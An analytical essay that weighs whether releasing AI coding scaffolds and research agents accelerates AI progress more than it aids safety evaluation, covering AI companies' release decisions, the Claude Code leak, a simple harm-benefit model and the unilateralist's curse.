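Anthropic began selling Claude Code and released its components as a library that developers can import into their own programs. It now offers a hosted service for running agents.

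A method that nearly doubles a system's score makes AI more capable in any ordinary sense, and Anthropic publicly explained how to copy it. All this would fit the 2023 statement if "capabilities" there had a narrower meaning, research on training models. The influence of the guides is harder to establish. Barbaste and colleagues found that the eleven scaffolds they studied follow much of Anthropic's advice, but left open whether developers had learned it from Anthropic or discovered it themselves.

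Anthropic's general justification is that commercial success pays for safety research on the most advanced models and gives it influence over policy and the rest of the industry. Commercial success does pay for safety research, but in the one week for which figures exist, safety work received only about 6% of the company's research compute. There is also some evidence that it brings influence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Altman would probably have paid less attention to the same promise from a small research institute.

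Whether Anthropic will use its success for safety depends on who controls it. Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. He thinks the trust is a good governance body but does not specialise in AI safety.

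He also criticises the prospectus for mentioning the risk of human extinction only briefly and for playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares to the public has reasons to sound ordinary, so the prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do in a crisis. But it does show that Anthropic no longer presents restraint about capabilities as part of its case for existing.

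The way Anthropic released its tools fits a commercial strategy better than the 2023 policy. It published guides that taught outsiders to build agents, which helps sell Claude, but tried to keep Claude Code's source secret, which protected it from competitors. A company mainly concerned about acceleration would have had more reason to withhold the guides.

### OpenAI's open scaffold and its break with Cursor

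OpenAI develops the command-line version of Codex in public. This has helped safety in at least one way, by making it easier for METR to compare scaffolds. It also makes commercial sense, because OpenAI earns its money from access to its models, and a free scaffold that programmers can inspect and modify gives them a reason to pay for that access. OpenAI has kept its leading models closed, and these are harder to replace than the scaffold.

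When a company publishes an agent's code, competitors can build on it. Google released Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, under an open licence. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Alibaba used that code as the starting point for Qwen Code and tuned it for its own models. Google has since announced a successor to Gemini CLI and has not published its source. Barbaste and colleagues see this and similar moves as a sign that companies now treat scaffolds as strategic infrastructure. Safety doesn't seem to have influenced Google's decision to publish the first tool's code or its decision not to publish the successor's.

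In August 2026, OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor. SpaceX had agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion and also owns xAI, which develops the competing Grok models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It added that its upcoming model, Astra, gave it a new level of responsibility for how customers used its technology. OpenAI proposed ending access on November 12, the longest notice the contract allowed, and said Cursor would not get future models.

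The main criticism is that the decision also benefits OpenAI. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision uses access to models against competitors and strengthens Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) adds that Europe's rules on switching cloud services, which protect customers who leave a provider, don't cover customers whose provider drops them.

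Distrust of the customer or a desire to hurt a competitor would each have led OpenAI to end the contract, so the cancellation alone can't show which motive was stronger. The timing fits OpenAI's explanation, because the contract gave it only a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. Better evidence would be how OpenAI treats other toolmakers that compete with Codex but have not broken any agreements.

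The decision does little to slow the use of coding agents, and OpenAI never claimed it would. According to IDC, Cursor's users can still connect to supported OpenAI models through their own OpenAI accounts, and anyone else can switch to Codex. The decision may have a larger effect on independent toolmakers, who have learned that a supplier can withdraw from even one of the market's most successful products.

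### What followed from the Claude Code leak

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source. This was a rough test of how much it matters when the code of a leading scaffold becomes public. Companies usually distribute such programs in a scrambled form that is hard to read. According to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked*, version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links the scrambled code back to the original. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, found the file, which contained about 512,000 lines of code, and posted a link to it.

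*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the leak of Claude Code's source code to human error in packaging and said no customer data or credentials had leaked. The model's parameters weren't exposed either. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

Anthropic withdrew the file quickly, but by then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Within two days, developers had used AI to rewrite it in other programming languages. The best-known rewrite, Claw Code, collected about 100,000 stars on GitHub within days. (A star is a kind of bookmark, so this measures interest and not use.)

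*Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that Anthropic's copyright notices covered direct copies of the leaked Claude Code source but not AI rewrites of it. No court has decided whether an AI rewrite of leaked code counts as independent work. Anthropic's copyright claim may also be weak, because the law requires a human author and Claude Code's creator has said that Claude writes all of its code. Developers may therefore be unable to rely on copyright to control a scaffold after it leaks.

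Nolan expected that competitors might use the leaked code to improve their own products. Over the following months, rival tools became more like Claude Code. Codex copied its names for hooks, and the open-source agent OpenHands adopted its plugin format. But users need to know these names and formats to extend Claude Code, so competitors could have learned them without the leak.

Some of the other changes concern internal design. OpenHands also adopted Claude Code's way of dividing its prompt into a fixed part, which the model's supplier can store and reuse cheaply, and a part that changes. Codex began using a model to decide whether an action needs the user's approval, a feature only Claude Code had in April. These changes are more likely to be lessons from the leak, but Barbaste and colleagues don't trace them to it. Developers also copy from each other when nothing has leaked. In source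 code comments, the developers of Hermes, another open-source agent, credit four other projects for ideas.

There is no sign that the leak made rival tools noticeably more capable. In February, a month before the leak, METR had found that Claude Code did no better than a simple loop, so on METR's tasks there was no advantage for competitors to copy. Liu and Han published similar results in October. On their 45 hard bug reports, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. OpenCode's developers could have learned something from the leaked code, but mini-SWE-agent still has only one tool and no way of shortening its history, so it can't have matched Claude Code by copying its more elaborate features.

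Liu and Han also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold. With the model held fixed, the updates did not significantly improve scores and nearly doubled token use. If a scaffold's own developers gained so little from months of changes, competitors probably couldn't have gained much by reading them.

This evidence comes mostly from tasks on which good scaffolds perform similarly. But Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent when Hu and colleagues had models write whole programs, so its code may contain something useful for long and unfamiliar work. A fair test would compare versions of rival tools from before and after the leak on such tasks, using the same model.

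The leak didn't visibly hurt Anthropic's business, since its revenue more than doubled the following quarter. Nobody can measure whether the leak sped up AI progress as a whole, because any effect would be tiny compared with the changes in models over the same months. The clearest benefit was that researchers could study the internals of one of the most popular coding agents. On this evidence, a developer has little reason to worry about publishing an ordinary scaffold. The leak is weaker evidence about specialised scaffolds that make a model much better at something dangerous.

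### Calls to slow AI development

In September 2026, several AI executives called for slower AI progress. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. ANI reported that Altman agreed with the general aim.

None of the three steps is specifically about coding tools or scaffolds, and Anthropic committed only to the first. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't slow down alone, because it thinks the other two steps would be useless unless the whole industry took part. Anthropic has therefore given itself no reason to hold back Claude Code.

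The first step could still affect developer tools indirectly. Evaluators working inside a company could see the scaffolds that its own researchers use, which the public knows very little about. They could also test a new model in those scaffolds instead of relying, as METR did with OpenAI, on the company's assurance that it had shared every useful technique.

The effect of the second step would depend on what the companies agreed to limit. If they limited only the compute for training new models, they would have more reason to improve the scaffolds around existing ones. Christiano, who preferred better agents to larger models, might have welcomed that in 2023. But scaffolds like Locus could also help companies prepare their next models during the limit, and training would then advance faster once it ended. A limit on measured capability would also cover scaffolds, but the companies would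 have to agree on which scaffold to test with.

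## Weighing the two effects for a single tool

A developer with one particular tool in mind has to compare a small speed-up of AI progress with a small chance of learning something important. Days of preparation time can serve as a common unit, because acceleration uses them up and a timely discovery can give some back, for example when it leads a company to postpone a dangerous release. In present days,

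harm = q·d·(1 − c·v)

benefit = p·w·u

Here d is the number of days the tool would bring AI progress forward if nobody else built anything like it, and q is the share of that effect that would not have happened anyway. The clawback c and the value of a later day v come from Christiano's argument. For the opposing effect, p is the chance that the tool reveals a dangerous capability that people would otherwise have missed, w is the chance that this changes an important decision, and u is the number of days the changed decision is worth.

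### A coding tool whose ideas spread

Suppose a coding tool, together with the imitations it inspires, raises the value that customers get from AI models by 0.1%. By the earlier formula for training budgets, with a at 0.5, AI companies then spend 0.2% more on training. Suppose also that training compute grows fivefold a year and that 0.2% more money buys 0.2% more compute. At that rate, compute grows by 0.2% in a little under half a day anyway, so the extra money puts the companies that far ahead of schedule:

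d = 365 × ln(1.002) / ln(5) ≈ 0.45 days

If q is 0.2 and there is no clawback, the harm is 0.09 days, or about two hours. If p is 2%, w is 10% and u is 30 days, the benefit is 0.06 days, or about an hour and a half, so the tool does slightly more harm than good.

All these inputs are illustrative, and a moderate clawback would reverse the answer. If c is 0.25 and v is 2, c·v is 0.5 and the harm falls to 0.045 days, which is less than the benefit. The harm and benefit are equal when c·v is about a third, so they nearly cancel if c stays at 0.25 and v is 1.5.

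An effect of 0.2% on training budgets is also a lot for one tool. If each of Anthropic's roughly 11,900 large customers raised the company's training budget by that much, the increases would add up to about 24 times the budget. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, and that it had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He called this a wild guess, but it suggests that very few coding tools have a d close to half a day.

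The earlier estimate for a toolmaker who spends as much as the average large customer was at most about 0.01%, which makes d about half an hour. If nine out of ten users would have bought the same tokens anyway, the harm is about three minutes. With w and u as before, the tool's expected benefit equals that harm if it has a 1 in 1,300 chance of revealing a capability that people would otherwise have missed. Another general coding tool might not have even that chance, because testers can already run models in several good ones.

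### A private test and a research agent

Suppose instead that a developer builds a scaffold to test how well models can hack, keeps it private and shares the results only with the company that makes the model. Usage fees of $50,000 a year would speed up training by less than a minute. The larger risk is that the company learns from the results how to improve its next model. If this helps as much as 0.02% more compute would, d is 0.045 days. Fewer people build specialised scaffolds, so q might be 0.5. General tools handle some hacking tasks badly, so p might be 5%. The results go straight to people who decide on safeguards, so w might be 30%.

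Both effects are larger for an agent built to automate AI research, like Locus. If it makes research at the leading companies 0.5% faster for a year, and progress depends only on research speed, then d is 1.83 days. The companies also build such agents themselves, so q might be 0.3. The agent could well show that a model is closer to automating AI research than anyone thought, so p might be 10%.

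| Tool | d (days) | q | Harm if c·v = 0 | Harm if c·v = 0.5 | p | w | Benefit if u = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Private evaluation scaffold | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 5% | 30% | 0.45 |
| Agent for AI research | 1.83 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 10% | 10% | 0.30 |

The private scaffold's benefit is about 20 times its harm, so the benefit would still be larger if several of these guesses were too generous. But the scaffold could also be useless if the company already leaves a wide margin in its tests, because w is then close to zero.

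The research agent does more harm than good unless the clawback is large, and a large clawback is hard to defend for this kind of tool. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI will speed up its own development more and more as it approaches human-level ability. A better research agent would then shorten the later period, when time is worth most. If all the lost days come from that period and v is 2, the harm doubles to 1.1 present days.

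Forethought also proposes that AI companies set themselves speed limits. Each company would work out how fast it can advance safely and commit to going no faster, unless a demonstrably less cautious competitor would otherwise overtake it. A company already at its limit could use a research agent to save money but not to advance faster, so d for that company would be close to zero.

These sums cover only time, so they leave out the harm that attackers could do with the hacking scaffold if the developer sold it.

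### Checking the inputs

The easiest mistake is to count the same thing in both q and c. Suppose a competitor would have released the same feature six months later. A builder can cite this as a reason for a low q, because the feature was coming anyway, and also for a high clawback, c, because progress six months from now will lack the boost from the competitor's release. Doing both discounts the harm twice. The clawback should include only the slowdown that results from the acceleration remaining after q is applied. For the coding tool, if half of the 0.25 clawback was replacement by competitors, c falls to 0.125, the harm rises to 0.068 days and the tool is harmful again.

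Another mistake is to apply q to the harm but not to the benefit. If other tools would soon have revealed four-fifths of what this one reveals, the chance of a discovery falls from 2% to 0.4% and the benefit falls to 0.012 days, about an eighth of the harm without a clawback.

It is uncertain how much progress the extra money buys, and the estimate could be too high or too low. While chips are scarce, 0.2% more spending buys less than 0.2% more compute because some of the money goes to higher prices. Progress also comes from better algorithms. If these triple what each unit of compute can do every year, compute and algorithms together improve 15-fold a year, and 0.2% more compute brings progress forward by only 0.27 days. But if chip shortages slowed the growth of compute to a doubling each year, and algorithms stood still, 0.2% more compute would bring progress forward by a full day, because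 companies would take that long to grow their compute by 0.2%. A chip shortage therefore makes extra compute harder to buy but increases the time it saves.

The value of u is probably the most generous guess in the table. Thirty days is realistic if a discovery causes the leading company to hold back a dangerous model for a month and nobody else reaches the same level during that month. If a competitor is only a week behind, the delay gives the world about a week, and the coding tool's benefit falls to 0.014 days.

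A builder who wants to go ahead can easily choose numbers that justify it. With p between 0.5% and 5%, w between 2% and 30%, and u between 7 and 90 days, the benefit ranges from one minute to 32 hours, and none of these inputs is absurd. It helps to write the inputs down before multiplying them, or to have someone who dislikes the project choose them. The break-even value is also more useful than the result. It is hard to tell whether p is 1% or 3%, but a builder who needs p to be 20% to break even should be able to name the capability the tool is likely to reveal.

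### When somebody else would build it

A commenter on Christiano's post thought the main question is what people would do anyway, because the answer determines which other arguments matter. The commenter's example was ChaosGPT, a 2023 agent whose maker had told it to destroy humanity. If somebody was going to build it soon anyway, cautiously testing something similar in a controlled environment first was clearly good, even if everything else in Christiano's post was wrong. But building a better version that users wouldn't have tried, or building it much sooner, was probably bad.

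In the formula, q is close to zero for the cautious test, so the test does hardly any harm. The test is still beneficial because the tester learns the result before the public gets the agent. A commercial product released at the same time as its competitors lacks this advantage.

The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance what people will try, and q can be hard to estimate even afterwards. For example, defenders of the early research on reinforcement learning from human feedback were sure that others would have adopted the method, or something just as good, by the time it mattered. A critic replied that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up the method before ChatGPT except Anthropic, many of whose staff came from OpenAI. The critic also remembered supporters arguing, before ChatGPT, that the work was valuable because it probably wouldn't happen without them.

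Christiano thought that the method became more important commercially over time, and that it became more certain that others would use it. The same should hold for coding tools. A feature that would greatly increase revenue has a high d, but many companies are looking for it, so its q is low. A high value for both is suspicious unless the builder knows something competitors don't.

The argument that someone else will build the tool weakens when many people make that argument. Suppose ten developers could each build the same tool, and each independently has a 30% chance of doing so. For any one of them, the chance that none of the other nine builds it is 0.7⁹, or 4%. Each can truthfully say that their own decision hardly matters, although the tool would not exist if all ten held back. If each had only a 5% chance of building it, the chance that none of the other nine would build it would be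 63%.

Developers who read the same forums and worry about the same risks will often reach the same conclusion. A developer who decides to build a tool because others will build it anyway should therefore expect similar people to decide the same, and should consider what happens if they all do. This matters little for a tool like Cale's, because most of his competitors had probably never considered the question and would have carried on regardless. It matters more for a specialised hacking scaffold, because fewer people can build one and many of them have thought carefully about whether they should.

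AI companies use the argument too. Hoque's *Stop calling it inevitable* quotes Amodei, who argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping AI or slowing it substantially is untenable because other companies would build it "nearly as fast". Hoque accepts the logic but thinks Amodei's own part in building AI discredits it. That is a reason to distrust Amodei's judgement, but the argument could still be right. A better reply is that when a company is large, even the small part of its effect that competitors wouldn't replace can do a lot of harm. If a leading company's work brought AI forward by 100 days and competitors would have supplied 95 of them, the remaining five would still be more than 50 times the coding tool's harm. Amodei's later call for the whole industry to coordinate its pace fits the example of the ten developers, in which one developer's refusal changes little but a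 refusal by all ten would have a large effect.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises even when everyone is well-meaning and unbiased. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides by their own estimate of whether it would do good, the person most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the benefit. The name comes from the "winner's curse" at auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

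In the mathematical version, an action has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it with a random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one person wrongly considers a harmful action good is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would act wrongly 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

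People can correct for this without talking to each other by acting only when their estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when the true values of possible actions vary as much as the errors do, the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations for two people and 1 for four. If the builder's estimates are typically off by 0.05 days and three other people could build the same thing, the builder should want an estimated net benefit of at least 0.05 days. The coding tool with a clawback had a net benefit of 0.015 days, which is well below that.

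Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that those able to act hold a majority vote or, if that is impractical, act only when a majority would probably approve. They note that such a vote could leave out people who never acquired the ability to act because they thought the action was harmful. The commenter in Cale's thread who avoids scaffold work is one of these people, and a poll of working toolmakers would almost entirely miss the view that such work is harmful.

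Open Philanthropy made this kind of check before it paid for better measurements of AI. In *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023), Cotra invited applications to build benchmarks for agents and to study how language models affect the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, so she first asked 47 experienced people in AI safety whether funding it would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea, and one leaned negative.

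A critic objected that she had chosen the respondents herself, that the survey wasn't anonymous and that she had a lot of influence over funding in their field. These are good reasons to suspect that true support was lower, though it would have had to be much lower to change the majority.

Habryka's answer leaned positive, but he would have disliked a $5 million project to train models in many different game environments. Nate Soares of MIRI answered that he had no idea, and he saw no workable plan for responding once tests found dangerous capabilities. If he is right, w is close to zero for every tool in the table. Open Philanthropy also excluded projects to build more capable agents or tools, so the respondents' approval of measurement is little evidence of what they thought of products like Cale's.

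The curse applies only loosely to coding tools. In the model, one person's action decides the outcome, and everyone who could act cares only about the common good. But many companies already sell coding agents, so one developer's decision has little effect, and they sell them for profit. The model fits better when nobody has acted yet and one release is enough, as with the first public scaffold that makes AI models much better at hacking.

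Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection themselves, that much progress came from people who ignored the majority. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, but Daniel Ellsberg did it anyway. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have kept such actions too rare. They think this pressure is weaker in modern science, which rewards originality. It is probably weaker still in the software business, where investors and users reward whoever releases something first.

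### A high bar for advancing capabilities

Cale hesitated for a simpler reason, believing that the bar for advancing capabilities should be high. One way to make this precise is to require a tool's benefit to be several times its harm. If the factor is three, the coding tool fails with or without the clawback, because its benefit is at most 1.3 times its harm. The research agent also fails, and the private evaluation scaffold passes easily. These results are the same whether p is 2% or 3%.

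This margin makes sense because the person doing the calculation usually wants to build the tool. It also protects against the unilateralist's curse. The rule will sometimes stop a tool that would have been slightly beneficial, but in the example the world would lose less than an hour and a half of preparation time.

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objects to slowing AI down by keeping it less useful. Christiano compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He also warns that safety researchers who avoid everything useful may end up doing no engineering and then struggle to put their own ideas into practice. This is a strong objection to a rule that forbids safety research with commercial side effects, but a weaker one to Cale's rule, because his project was a commercial product with a possible side effect on safety.

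What the developer would otherwise work on may matter more than either the tool's harm or its benefit. Suppose 1,000 people work full time on AI safety and the developer would be an average one among them. A year of the developer's work would be a thousandth of the field's yearly effort, or about a third of a day of the whole field's work. That is four times the harm from the coding tool and six times its benefit. For a developer who could do safety work, the chance to contribute that much is a much better reason to turn down the tool than the two hours of harm it might do. A developer who would otherwise write ordinary business software would give up only the fun of the project and any income from it by turning it down.
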